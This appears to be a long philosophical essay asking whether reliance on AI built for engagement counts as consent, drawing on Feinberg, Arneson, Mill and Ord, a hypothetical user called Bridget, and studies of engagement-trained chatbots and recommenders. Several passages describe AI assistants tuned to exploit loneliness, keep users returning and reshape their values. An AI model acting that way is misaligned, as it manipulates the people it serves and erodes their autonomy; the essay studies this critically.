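# Does it count as consent when people come to rely on AI built to hold their attention or change what they want?

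## What does it mean to say that people chose to depend on AI?

AI assistants, chatbots and recommender systems do many things that people used to do, decide or find out for themselves, from planning a trip to working out how to answer a difficult relative. A person who regularly lets a system do such things relies on it. Reliance becomes dependence once giving it up is hard or would leave the person worse off. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that very helpful AI could enfeeble people, and that people who grow less capable while AI makes their world more complex may eventually lose effective control of it. As everyday examples, it says that many people can barely find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps and cannot call their family without the phone's contact list.

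Nobody forced the maps on them, though, and a common reply to the worry starts from that fact. It amounts to an argument from consent:

1. People freely choose to rely on AI systems.
2. What a person freely chooses does not wrong that person.
3. So a dependence on AI that people have chosen is neither a wrong done to them nor a catastrophe.

Premise 2 is an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a willing person suffers no wrong. It is why a boxer cannot sue over an ordinary punch. The maxim applies to wrongs, not harms. The punch may still break the boxer's nose, but because he consented, he has no complaint against the man who threw it.

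The discussion below concerns premise 1. Few people would reject premise 2 outright if "freely" is taken in its full sense, but then premise 2 can't be used to defend anything until someone has shown that the choice was free. People disagree about how free the choice has to be. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the standard rises with the harm a person risks. The argument also shifts from reliance in premise 1 to dependence in the conclusion, and a person can choose to rely on something without choosing to depend on it.

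### Can a future that people want be a catastrophe?

The maxim has no bearing on catastrophes, so the second half of the conclusion needs a further premise, that an outcome people chose for themselves cannot be a catastrophe. Some of the best-known writing on the subject denies this. In *The precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, Ord (2020) counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form" and has hardly anything of value. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, explains in its entry on dystopia that Ord sorts such worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them. A dystopia is undesired if none do, enforced if some do, and desired if most do.

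Ord does hold that people can want a catastrophe, but his examples are much more extreme than comfortable dependence on AI. A post on the same forum, *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, quotes them: worlds that forever fail to recognise some key injustice, worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds whose people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines incapable of feeling, without realising the difference. The last is the closest to dependence on AI, but the loss there is that the machines feel nothing. The EA Forum entry adds a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which mass outsourcing to AI agents or digital uploads ends in a world with no consciousness at all. This too is far more extreme than a population that cannot pick a restaurant without help. Anyone who puts ordinary dependence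 in Ord's category has to show both that it is locked in and that it has removed most of the future's value.

Whether people agreed to an outcome matters to some definitions of catastrophe and not to others. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several definitions, including one that counts any event that costs humanity a large fraction of its future value. Under that definition, agreement could matter only indirectly. If living by one's own choices is part of what makes a future valuable, a future that people chose has lost somewhat less value. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives intention a larger role. Its final premise classes the disempowerment of nearly everyone as an existential catastrophe if it is both permanent and "unintentional", so the premise does not cover disempowerment that people meant to bring about. The argument from consent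 therefore has some force here, provided that the choice was real and that humanity is the sort of thing that can make it.

### Trying, continuing, handing over, giving up

"Choosing AI" can mean at least four things: trying a system, continuing to use it, handing more over to it, or giving up the ability to do without it. People who argue from consent treat these as one choice, but their argument is strongest for trying a system, which matters least.

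Trying an AI system takes little effort and is easy to undo, but a person trying one knows almost nothing yet about what living with it will be like. She knows more by the time she continues using it, but she may never decide to continue, since continuing only requires not stopping. People usually hand over more to a system in small steps, and permission for one step does not carry over to the next. For example, someone who lets an assistant sort her letters has not given it permission to answer them.

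Reliance on a system becomes dependence when people give up the ability to do without it, and hardly anyone does that on purpose. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) collect evidence on how this happens at work. Financial professionals who used decision-support systems reported that as they relied on them more, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do the tasks unaided. Auditors who had worked mainly with audit-support software were less able to perform audit tasks than auditors of similar experience who had not. In an experiment on peer review, students gave concrete and relevant feedback with an AI tool, but wrote shorter and more generic comments after the researchers took it away. The finding about financial professionals rests on self-reports. Buijsman and colleagues also point out that the students may not have lost a skill, because the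 study did not follow them for long. They may never have developed it.

It would be odd to say that the auditors chose to become worse auditors. They chose the software, or more likely their employers did. A defender of the argument can answer that whoever chooses an activity accepts its foreseeable results, as a smoker accepts the risk to his lungs. That seems right if the person did foresee the result. Consent to using the software can then include consent to later dependence on it, but only for someone who foresaw that dependence.

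### What consent is not

The consent the maxim requires is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. Companies and researchers mostly measure things other than consent.

Use is the easiest to count, but a log showing that someone opened an app forty times a day is poor evidence of what she allowed its maker to do to her. Satisfaction is a state of mind that generally comes afterwards. A surgeon wrongs a patient by operating without permission, even if the patient is delighted with the result, but does not wrong one who agreed with full knowledge and later bitterly regrets it. A purchase does involve an act of permission. The subscriber plainly permits the company to take her money and supply the service, but whether she also permitted it to work on her habits or tastes depends on what she thought she was buying.

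People consent by conduct all the time, without signing a form. A man who sits down in a barber's chair has agreed to a haircut, because he and the barber both know what the chair is for. The user and the developer of an AI assistant often share that kind of understanding about the service itself, such as planning a trip, but not about any of the things the developer did to bring the user back.

### Dependence without loss of autonomy

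A person can depend on AI and still run her own life, so we can't call her dependence bad without asking whether she chose it. Buijsman and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own. Its two main conditions are competence, which covers mental capacities for deciding such as memory, planning and self-control, and authenticity, which requires that the values behind a decision really belong to the person. A coder who works with an AI assistant for years may gradually lose part of the ability to write code alone. If coder and assistant together produce better code than the coder ever did, the loss may be unproblematic, because the coder has given up autonomy in one task and gained it over larger aims. But Buijsman and colleagues regard a loss of autonomy in making decisions, or in control over one's values, as much more problematic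 than a loss in coding or mental arithmetic.

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher places dependence on AI in a longer history of outsourcing. People have accountants do their tax returns, and use pen and paper for sums they could not do in their heads. A person with pen and paper, taken as one system, calculates better than the person alone, because the paper replaces a hard mental task with easier ones. Critics of dependence therefore risk sounding like Socrates in Plato's *Phaedrus*, who complained that writing would weaken memory and give students only the appearance of wisdom. Danaher thinks this comparison is unfair to the critics, because AI may change people's thinking in different ways than writing did, and because Socrates looks wrong only in hindsight, which nobody has yet about AI.

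The disagreement is about what happens to the effort that people save. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by extending the number of operations people can perform without thinking about them. He saw thought as scarce and best kept for decisive moments. Nicholas Carr, a critic of automation whose case Danaher reconstructs, replies that Whitehead assumes people will put the saved effort into better thinking, when their ability to do that thinking may decay from lack of use. Carr cites the generation effect, discovered by psychologists in the 1970s, in which people recall material better when memorising it took more mental work. This supports a claim about memory, but it does not show that a person who lets software choose her dinner will later choose a career badly.

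Handing decisions over can itself be an exercise of autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, include consenting to guidance by others among the things a person can do autonomously. Yet their model also counts exercise as a dimension of autonomy, so someone who is able to run her own life but doesn't do so lacks a part of full autonomy. These two points conflict for a person who has handed over nearly everything, because she made that decision autonomously but now makes few others. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that it matters how important the decisions are, so handing over her friendships is different from handing over her shopping.

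### Two influences on the choice

If dependence is not bad in itself, any objection to it has to be about how it arose. Two kinds of influence matter most, and people discussing AI often treat them as one.

Engagement is measured use of a system, such as clicks, session length, messages sent and return visits. Engagement optimisation is training or tuning a system to increase engagement or a close stand-in for it, such as the user's instant approval. Preference shaping is changing what a user wants or values, whether or not anyone intends the change.

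A developer can optimise for engagement without changing what users want. Sometimes this is harmless, as when a faster search box brings people back more often, but it can also be unwelcome. An app that sends a user reminders when she is usually bored may double her visits without changing her preferences, including her wish to spend an evening without her phone.

Preferences can also change when nobody is trying to increase use. A hospital gains nothing when doctors open a diagnostic tool more often than they need to, but Buijsman and colleagues argue that working with decision-support systems can bias how professionals form values within their field. A doctor whose tool prints the cost beside every recommended treatment might, after some years, give cost more weight than she used to, without ever having reconsidered the matter.

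An AI system can hold people's attention and change what they want at the same time, since one way to increase use is to make users want more of what the system supplies. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* describes artificial companions that are tuned to one person's interests and sense of humour and never ask for a compromise or start a fight. Someone who spends years with such a companion may return to it because it is pleasant. She may also come to find the demands of human friends tiresome, which changes her reason for returning.

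### Bridget

Bridget, a hypothetical user, has had an AI assistant for two years. It now makes most of her personal decisions, including what she eats, which invitations she accepts, how she words messages to her sister, and whether she should look for another job. She could go back to making these decisions herself, but she is out of practice and would struggle. She says she is content, and she means it. She could have come to rely on the assistant this much in three different ways.

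In the informed history, Bridget reads about what happens to people who stop deciding things for themselves. She tries the assistant for three months, goes without it for one, and concludes that she would rather put that effort into her garden and her choir. She expects to get worse at deciding and accepts that. She reviews the arrangement twice a year.

In the hooked history, she installs the assistant to plan a holiday. Its developer has tuned it to keep users coming back. It messages her in the evenings, when she is alone, and tends to end conversations on a question she feels she ought to answer. Several times she means to cut down. She never chooses to hand over decisions about her job or her sister, but it happens gradually as one evening's question leads to the next. Her values haven't changed, and when she thinks about it, she still believes that people should make up their own minds.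 But the arrangement is comfortable, and it no longer bothers her.

In the changed version of Bridget's story, nobody has tuned the assistant to increase use, and she decides each step openly. At the start she values working things out for herself, including quarrels with her sister. The assistant consistently advises her as if decisions were chores and a smooth week were a success, and over two years she comes to see things that way too. By her new standards, the assistant is excellent and her old habits were a waste of energy, but by the standards she held when she installed it, she has lost something she cared about.

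After the two years, the three Bridgets have the same usage logs, give the same satisfaction ratings and pay the same subscription. Nobody could tell which history a Bridget had by measuring her present use or contentment, so such measurements cannot establish premise 1, which is a claim about how she came to depend on the AI.

The view that history doesn't matter if all three are equally content is a respectable one about welfare, but it abandons the argument from consent, because it relies on her contentment rather than her choice. A better defence of the hooked and changed histories is that everyone's habits and tastes come from somewhere. Parents, schools and friends shaped what Bridget valued before she ever had an assistant, and nobody asked her permission for that either. If influence alone were enough to spoil a choice, neither the informed Bridget nor anyone else would have chosen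 freely. A critic of premise 1 therefore has to say what is wrong with these particular influences. This is harder to do for the changed history than for the hooked one, since the changed Bridget never drifted. She made a decision at every step, and each was a good one by the standards she held at the time.

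## How voluntary must the choice be?

Choices can be more or less voluntary, so anyone who asks whether Bridget chose her dependence freely has to say how voluntary the choice must be. Philosophers have mostly discussed this in a debate about paternalism, which is interference with a person for her own good. That debate is relevant here even though nobody has proposed taking Bridget's assistant away from her. *Paternalism* (Grill 2012) notes that the same standard of voluntariness can apply both to what a person does and to what she consents to. In both cases, the aim is to find out whether the choice is really hers.

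### Mill's bridge and the contract into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should leave people alone as long as they harm nobody else. In an apparent exception, he thought a bystander could use force to stop a man from crossing a damaged bridge if the man didn't know it was unsafe and couldn't be warned. Grill reads Mill as not counting this as interference, because the man would have agreed to be stopped if he had known about the damage.

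The encyclopedia uses the case to distinguish two views. A soft paternalist holds the man back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die, she has to let him go. A hard paternalist thinks she may sometimes keep holding him back even then.

Grill sees a danger in Mill's reasoning. Hardly anyone foresees all the consequences of her actions, so a meddler could claim in almost any case that the person would have welcomed the interference. A critic might make this kind of claim about Bridget, saying she would never have installed the assistant had she known what two years of it would do to her. He may be right, but he needs evidence about Bridget and her values, not just about what a sensible person would have done in her place.

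Mill also thought the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, even though the man may know exactly what he is signing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Mill as restricting autonomy in the short run to protect it in the long run, and says one could oppose mind-destroying drugs for the same reason.

Dependence on AI is only partly like a slavery contract, because a slave cannot leave. Bridget could cancel her subscription tonight, though she would then have some difficult months. Mill's reason for rejecting slavery contracts applies to her only if her loss is close to permanent and what she loses is the ability to run her own life, rather than a narrower skill such as wording a tactful message.

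### Feinberg's standard

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) defends soft paternalism, the view that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. He argues that interference should depend on whether a person's choice is "truly his", not on whether it is wise or dangerous. He thinks a choice that comes from ignorance or drugs may be as foreign to a person as one that someone else made for him.

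Feinberg describes a man, B, who is drunk and badly informed when he agrees to a dangerous proposal from another man, A. Others may rightly stop the deal. But if B agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, a soft paternalist no longer has grounds to stop it. A will not have wronged B, even if B gets hurt.

Because this example involves two people, it helps address the complaint that worrying about AI dependence is paternalistic. Feinberg points out that where B's consent is defective, stopping A prevents one person from harming another, which can be justified without paternalism. The same goes for Bridget and the developer of her assistant. If she did not voluntarily consent to something harmful that the developer did to her, a rule against it protects her from the developer, but if she did consent, the same rule would be hard paternalism. So whether the worry is paternalistic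 depends on whether the consent was valid, and that has to be settled first.

The philosopher Richard Arneson is one of Feinberg's main critics, but he gives a useful summary of the theory. According to Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, five things can make a choice less than fully voluntary on Feinberg's account. The AI examples here are additions:

- The person chooses under coercion or duress. An office worker has this complaint if her employer will dismiss anyone who refuses to use an assistant.
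- She is wrong about a fact that matters to the decision. For instance, she believes that she can stop using a skill for years without losing any of it.
- Her emotional state is unsuited to clear thinking, as when someone signs up for an artificial companion in the week after a funeral.
- She reasons badly. She might infer that because each task she hands over is harmless to hand over, it must be harmless to hand over all of them.
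- She hardly considers the matter, and taps "accept" because the button is there.

Grill's own list includes manipulation, which people find much harder to define than, say, a factual mistake.

Feinberg calls a choice perfectly voluntary when a calm, informed adult makes it without pressure. At the other extreme, someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to eat arsenic. Feinberg admits that most choices, perhaps all, fall short of the ideal. People marry while in love, buy houses in a hurry and agree to operations they only half understand. If only perfectly voluntary choices counted, hardly anyone would ever have consented to anything, and a critic who applied that standard to AI would have to apply it to mortgages too. Arneson similarly argues that a soft paternalist who sets the standard too high trivialises her own claim to respect people's right to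 decide for themselves.

Feinberg therefore requires only that a choice be voluntary enough. As Arneson explains it, the required level depends on how large and how irreversible the harm or risk of harm would be. Nobody needs to question a drunk man's order for a ham sandwich, for example. Grill compares giving blood with giving up one's life, and says the standard for the second might be so strict that other people could never be sure anyone had met it.

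One objection to this sliding threshold is that if all that matters is whether a choice is really hers, the size of the harm should make no difference, because a choice doesn't become less hers when more is at stake. The threshold seems to rest on an unacknowledged concern for her welfare. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, similarly accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

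One possible reply is that others seldom know how voluntary a choice was, and should want better evidence when a mistake would do more harm. That seems right, but it only helps in uncertain cases. I think a better reply starts from how people treat their own decisions. Most of us are happy to choose lunch on a whim but would be alarmed to find we had chosen a kidney operation that way. If a person wants to take more care over bigger decisions, then a careless big decision poorly expresses her own will, and the threshold can rise without anyone else deciding what is good for her. Some people are happy to make big decisions carelessly, though, and this reply doesn't work for them.

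Critics of AI dependence should also not infer from a bad result that the choice wasn't voluntary. Feinberg thinks that people who smoke or don't bother with seat belts are making an unreasonable judgement, but he accepts that thousands of them are perfectly rational. He lists five things that bear on whether a risk is reasonable: how likely the harm is, how serious it is, how likely the risky act is to achieve its goal, how much the goal matters to the person, and whether there is a safer way to reach it. Outsiders can check most of these, but they can't easily check how much it matters to someone to climb Everest, or to go without a salary for two years to write a novel. Similarly, a psychologist might be able to tell Bridget how quickly people get worse at deciding things, but she is the one who knows what her garden and her choir are worth to her.

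### Four choices, three Bridgets

Bridget's choice to try the assistant doesn't have to be very voluntary to count as consent, because the stakes are small and she can easily undo it. It hardly matters at this point that she hasn't read the terms. Her choice meets this low standard in all three versions of her story, the informed, the hooked and the changed. In each, she has permitted the assistant only to help with a holiday. The standard would be higher if many people who tried such an app became dependent on it and couldn't easily stop, because installing it would then be a serious risk in itself.

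The choice to keep using the assistant must be somewhat more voluntary with each month, as habits form and skills fade. The informed Bridget went without the assistant for a month and knew what she was returning to. The hooked Bridget is harder to judge. Several times she meant to cut down and didn't, which many people would take as proof that she was no longer choosing.

Feinberg is more cautious about such cases. He says that when a person lights another cigarette knowing that it is unreasonable, we often cannot blame compulsion or an irresistible passion. The choice seems fully voluntary, which puzzles him. He thinks coercing such a person would infringe her autonomy, although she may ask in advance to be coerced, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. So the hooked Bridget's broken resolutions do not by themselves show that her use was involuntary. A critic does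 better to point out that she doesn't know the developer tuned the assistant to bring her back, and that she takes its evening messages for ordinary helpfulness. If she would have turned the messages off had she known, she was mistaken about something that mattered to her decision.

How voluntary Bridget's choice to rely on the AI must be depends on which decisions she hands over. The choice can be barely voluntary if the AI only picks her dinner, but it must be much more voluntary if the AI decides how she handles a quarrel with her sister or whether she changes jobs. She doesn't have to approve each decision separately. Grill observes that people can give open-ended consent, for example when they hire a professional to manage their money, and can normally revoke it at any time. The informed Bridget has consented in this way, but the hooked Bridget never decided to hand over decisions about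 her sister or her job, so there is no choice to assess.

The changed Bridget, by contrast, thought about each step, and nobody coerced her. She does better than the hooked Bridget on most of Feinberg's tests. She lacked only one fact, that two years of this advice would change what she wanted from advice. The defects in a choice that Feinberg lists concern how well it serves the values a person has when she makes it, so his theory would mostly miss anything that went wrong in how she came to have those values.

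Bridget's choice must be most voluntary when she gives up the ability to decide for herself, because the loss affects nearly everything she does and takes a long time to repair. The informed Bridget seems to meet this standard, since she foresaw the loss and accepted it with more care than most people take in choosing a career. The hooked Bridget did neither and falls well short. The changed Bridget also falls short unless she foresaw where her steps were leading, because she could have thought carefully about each step without ever considering the loss.

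### Deciding and drifting

In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for a choice that is likely to transform a person's beliefs and values and that she cannot take back. The hooked Bridget never made such a choice. King Edward VIII may have made one when he gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and so may a gifted young person who has to choose between the piano and physics. Someone who opts must also believe that she has a genuine choice between live alternatives and that the choice will change her permanently.

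A person who lacks one of these beliefs is either converting or drifting. Converts typically feel that they have no alternative, so they don't believe they have a genuine choice. People who don't realise that what they are doing will change their lives are therefore drifting. They make choices all the time, but they think each one is ordinary.

Ullmann-Margalit adds that the rejected option stays with someone who has opted and becomes part of how she tells the story of her life. This suggests that we can roughly tell whether a person drifted by asking her what she turned down. The informed Bridget can say that she turned down a life in which she goes on making her own decisions, after living that way for a month. The hooked Bridget would be puzzled by the question, because she doesn't remember turning anything down.

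Bridget consented to the assistant's help each time she asked it to word a message, but those small acts of consent don't add up to consent to the reliance that grew from them, which she never considered. Similarly, a man who lends his neighbour one tool at a time has not agreed to give them all away, even if his shed is now empty.

People can, however, take small steps on purpose. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) lists small steps and delegation among the strategies people choose to save effort and reduce the risk of mistakes. A cautious user might decide to hand things over to an AI a little at a time and see how it goes. She may take exactly the same steps as someone who drifts, but she has consented to the process, provided she actually checks how it is going and could still turn back at that point.

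The hooked Bridget may at some point stop drifting, notice how much she has handed over, and decide to leave things as they are. That choice may be voluntary enough to permit what the assistant does from then on, although she makes it when going back has already become hard. But it doesn't permit what the assistant did over the previous two years. Whether her contentment could permit that is a separate question.

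None of this shows that anyone wronged Bridget. People drift into careers, friendships and towns, usually without anyone having done something to them that needed their permission. Ullmann-Margalit's cases are also more drastic than most reliance on software, which people can generally reverse with some effort. If Bridget drifted into dependence, the developer can't defend itself by saying she agreed to it, but it needs that defence only if it did something that would wrong her without her agreement. Playing on her loneliness to bring her back in the evenings might meet that condition, but helping her with a great many letters does not.

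### Knowing that you will regret it

Suppose a user knows she will probably regret her dependence later and goes ahead anyway. Arneson discusses a similar case to explain Feinberg's theory. Some young adults take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves. They know that older smokers tend to regret starting, since older people care more about health and less about style. Arneson says that if the choice is voluntary enough when they make it, a soft paternalist has no reason to ban it on behalf of their older selves. Young people also run up debts they will later think foolish, and their later regret does not cancel the debts.

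On this theory, voluntariness depends on how good the choice is when the person makes it, and she has the authority to make choices that her older self will dislike. So a survey in which many users regretted relying on a chatbot would not show that they had never consented, though it might be evidence of that, depending on why they regret it. Some might have learned something they should have known at the start, such as how the developer tuned the system, which would suggest that they made the original choice under a factual mistake. Others might have come to care about different things, like the older smokers, in which case their consent is still valid.

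Arneson stipulates that his smokers know the risks, but real smokers often start young and underestimate how hard it will be to stop. Feinberg put a question mark beside smoking when he offered it as an example of a risk that is both unreasonable and voluntary. I suspect most people who come to depend on an AI system know less about the risks than Arneson's smokers do, because smokers have had generations of older smokers to look at.

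### Is voluntariness the right thing to ask for?

Arneson describes the soft paternalist as fighting "a war on two fronts", one of them against hard antipaternalists, who think Feinberg asks too much of a choice. They think it is enough that a competent adult chooses without coercion and wrongs nobody else. Arneson once defended something close to this position in *Mill versus Paternalism*, where he called Feinberg's formula "a very severe hedging" of Mill's ban on paternalism. He no longer holds it, but he thinks Feinberg dismissed it too quickly.

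The best argument for it comes from an analogy Feinberg liked between a person's authority over her own life and a nation's authority over its territory. A sovereign nation has the right to mismanage itself. If the Mexican government based its economic policy on demonstrably false claims, Arneson says, nobody would think the United States could send in troops to correct it. Nations don't have to show that their choices are well informed before others respect them, and on this argument people shouldn't have to either.

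Arneson also thinks that Feinberg exaggerates when he treats a poorly considered choice as foreign to the person who makes it. A man who impulsively races his car on a foggy road may be acting entirely in character, and may be proud of being impulsive. In Grill's terms, a choice can be locally involuntary but globally voluntary. Plenty of AI users could likewise say that they have always taken the easy way and like themselves for it. The hooked Bridget couldn't say this, because she still believes that people should make up their own minds.

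Feinberg's best answer is the example of a man walking towards a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. He is competent and nobody is forcing him, so a hard antipaternalist has to let him fall into the river. Few people can accept that, and anyone who can't must accept that ignorance matters as well as coercion. The comparison with nations is also weaker than it looks. We object to the invasion of Mexico partly because invasions kill people and invaders usually have motives of their own, and neither is true of a passer-by who grabs a stranger's sleeve.

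Even if the hard antipaternalists were right, it would follow only that nobody may stop Bridget, not that she had permitted what the developer did. A person can have the right to walk into a shop without having agreed to whatever happens to her inside.

Arneson now argues against Feinberg from the other side, as a hard paternalist. He agrees that voluntary choice is important but thinks Feinberg makes "a fetish" of it. A lucky person can have a splendid life without ever making a choice that scores high on Feinberg's scale, and an unlucky person can make many highly voluntary choices that all end in disaster. Arneson thinks voluntary choice is a tool for getting what is valuable in life, and that we should set it aside when it doesn't work. He also finds it implausible that so much should depend on whether a choice falls just above or just below the threshold.

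Arneson tests Feinberg's theory on a young man, Tom, who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, which might be as small as someone else adopting the rabbit he wanted. Tom isn't ill or deceived, and he knows he would get over it. Arneson argues that Feinberg has to accept that Tom has a right to go ahead, and that something is badly wrong with a theory that implies this.

Feinberg would reply to Arneson that we respect people's choices because their lives are their own, not because the choices tend to turn out well, so it is no objection that they often turn out badly. In a passage that Arneson quotes, Feinberg says that the life a rash person endangers is "after all *his* life", and that he must therefore decide what to do with it. I find this convincing for climbers and novelists but much less so for Tom. In *Harm to Self* Feinberg treated a person's sovereignty over her own life as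 all or nothing, but Pope quotes him conceding two years later that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, although very slight and rarely enough to justify interference.

Arneson's criticism weakens the argument from consent less than it first appears to. He asks when others may override a voluntary choice, and he can say that they sometimes may without denying that the choice was voluntary. A hard paternalist could accept that the informed Bridget consented, and that the developer did not wrong her, and still want to protect her from the result. But his criticism, like Ord's examples, does undermine the claim that a chosen dependence cannot be a catastrophe.

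Arneson also objects that a rule protecting every choice above the threshold favors people who are good at choosing. They did nothing to merit that ability, and people who choose badly already have worse lives on average. He calls antipaternalism an ideology of the good choosers. The informed Bridget, with her trial month and her reviews, is a very good chooser and would do well under almost any rule. People who are bad at making decisions have more reason than she does to hand decisions to an assistant, and they are also less likely to notice how many they have handed over.

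## How does training for engagement produce reliance?

In the hooked history, Bridget's developer tuned her assistant to keep users coming back. Developers can do this with methods much like those used in recommender systems, which are simpler than assistants and select the posts, videos or products a person sees.

### The loop in a recommender

1. The platform logs what users do, such as what they click, share or watch to the end.
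2. It trains a model on the logs to predict what each user will do with items she hasn't seen yet.
3. It ranks the items by these predictions and shows her the ones at the top.
4. It logs what she does with them, and trains the model again.

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

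When a platform logs a user's behaviour, it leaves out her considered judgement of what she saw, and the later steps can't recover it. Someone who lingers on a post because it taught her something leaves the same entry in the log as someone who lingers because it made her furious. Some platforms run surveys or offer a "do not recommend" button, but Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely get this kind of feedback, so engagement remains the main target.

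### The loop in a chatbot

A chatbot writes each reply afresh, so its developer steers it with a reward model, a second model trained to score possible replies, rather than by ranking finished items. Developers often pay people to compare replies and train the reward model on those comparisons. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a cheaper method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They took their data from what users did on Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters.

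In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. The reward model learned from a large set of past conversations to estimate how likely a reply was to keep the user talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot without the reward model. Retention, the share of new users who kept returning, rose by more than 30%.

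These are the company's own figures, and the chatbot was very weak by today's standards. Chai's reward model also only chose among the chatbot's drafts and didn't change the chatbot itself. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain both models on users' latest conversations.

A user may send another message because she liked the last reply, because she is lonely, or because the reply was wrong and she wants to correct it. Chai also tried training on star ratings, which do express an opinion. But a user rates each reply just after reading it, before she can know what two years of such replies will do to her. A developer that trains on ratings therefore learns whether she liked the reply, but not whether she wants to rely on the chatbot.

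This kind of training could produce reliance as well as long conversations. Suppose Bridget asks how to word a message to her sister. The assistant could explain why such messages tend to go wrong and leave her to write her own, or it could write the message and offer to help with her sister's reply. Bridget is more likely to answer the offer, so a reward model like Chai's would tend to score the second response higher. Over thousands of such choices, the assistant would do more for her and teach her less, although nobody at the company had decided that it should. This is conjecture, since Irvine and colleagues did not study whether Chai's users, who mostly came to be entertained, handed over any decisions.

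Developers also have to choose which kind of use to increase. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that among the heaviest users of Zo, an older chatbot, those who had very long conversations came back less often, and those who came back very often had shorter conversations. This is only a correlation, but if it holds more widely, a developer could make people more reliant without making their conversations longer, since someone who checks every small decision with an assistant may have many short conversations with it.

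### Two selves, one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform whose operators want users to be happy but can only observe how long they stay. The operators therefore take a longer session to mean a happier user. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party host who finds the crisp bowl empty. He may conclude that his guests want more crisps, when some of them would rather he took the bowl away.

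Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. She sees items one at a time, and four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise be doing while she looks at an item.
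- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

The reflective self has had enough after 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. But the user can leave only when an item fails to grip her, so she stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items. She gains nothing from this overrun and loses *W* on each item. This gives two formulas:

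Average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average net value to the reflective self = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The reflective self then wants ten items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens when the platform makes its content more gripping and changes nothing else.

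| Chance that an item grips her (*p*) | Average items per session | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

The platform's staff would see sessions get longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform changes only *p*, the setting that makes sessions longest leaves the reflective self with a net value of zero.

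Now suppose the platform leaves *p* at zero and makes its content interesting for longer, so that *q* rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The average session again grows from 10 items to 20, but this time the reflective self's net value doubles to 20. The staff can't tell from session lengths which change they made.

The model still gives some support to the argument from consent, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app and takes the overrun into account. At *p* = 0.9 she is slightly better off for opening it. She has accepted the overrun to get the rest, much as a diner may choose a restaurant despite hating its music. This defence works if she knows how large the overrun will be, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that she can estimate it accurately. They also leave out habit, so in their model using the app today doesn't make her want it more tomorrow.

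### What social media users would have chosen

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested how far habit drives people's use of apps. They recorded the time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The lasting difference suggests that using the apps is partly a habit, and that cutting back weakens it.

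The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps in advance. In most cases, they could not override these limits on the spot. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks, and use fell by 22 minutes a day.

Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, meaning that people used the apps more than they would have chosen in advance, accounted for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. Habit accounts for a little over half of those minutes, because extra use today increases the wish to use the apps tomorrow. Without habit, self-control problems would add about 22 minutes a day.

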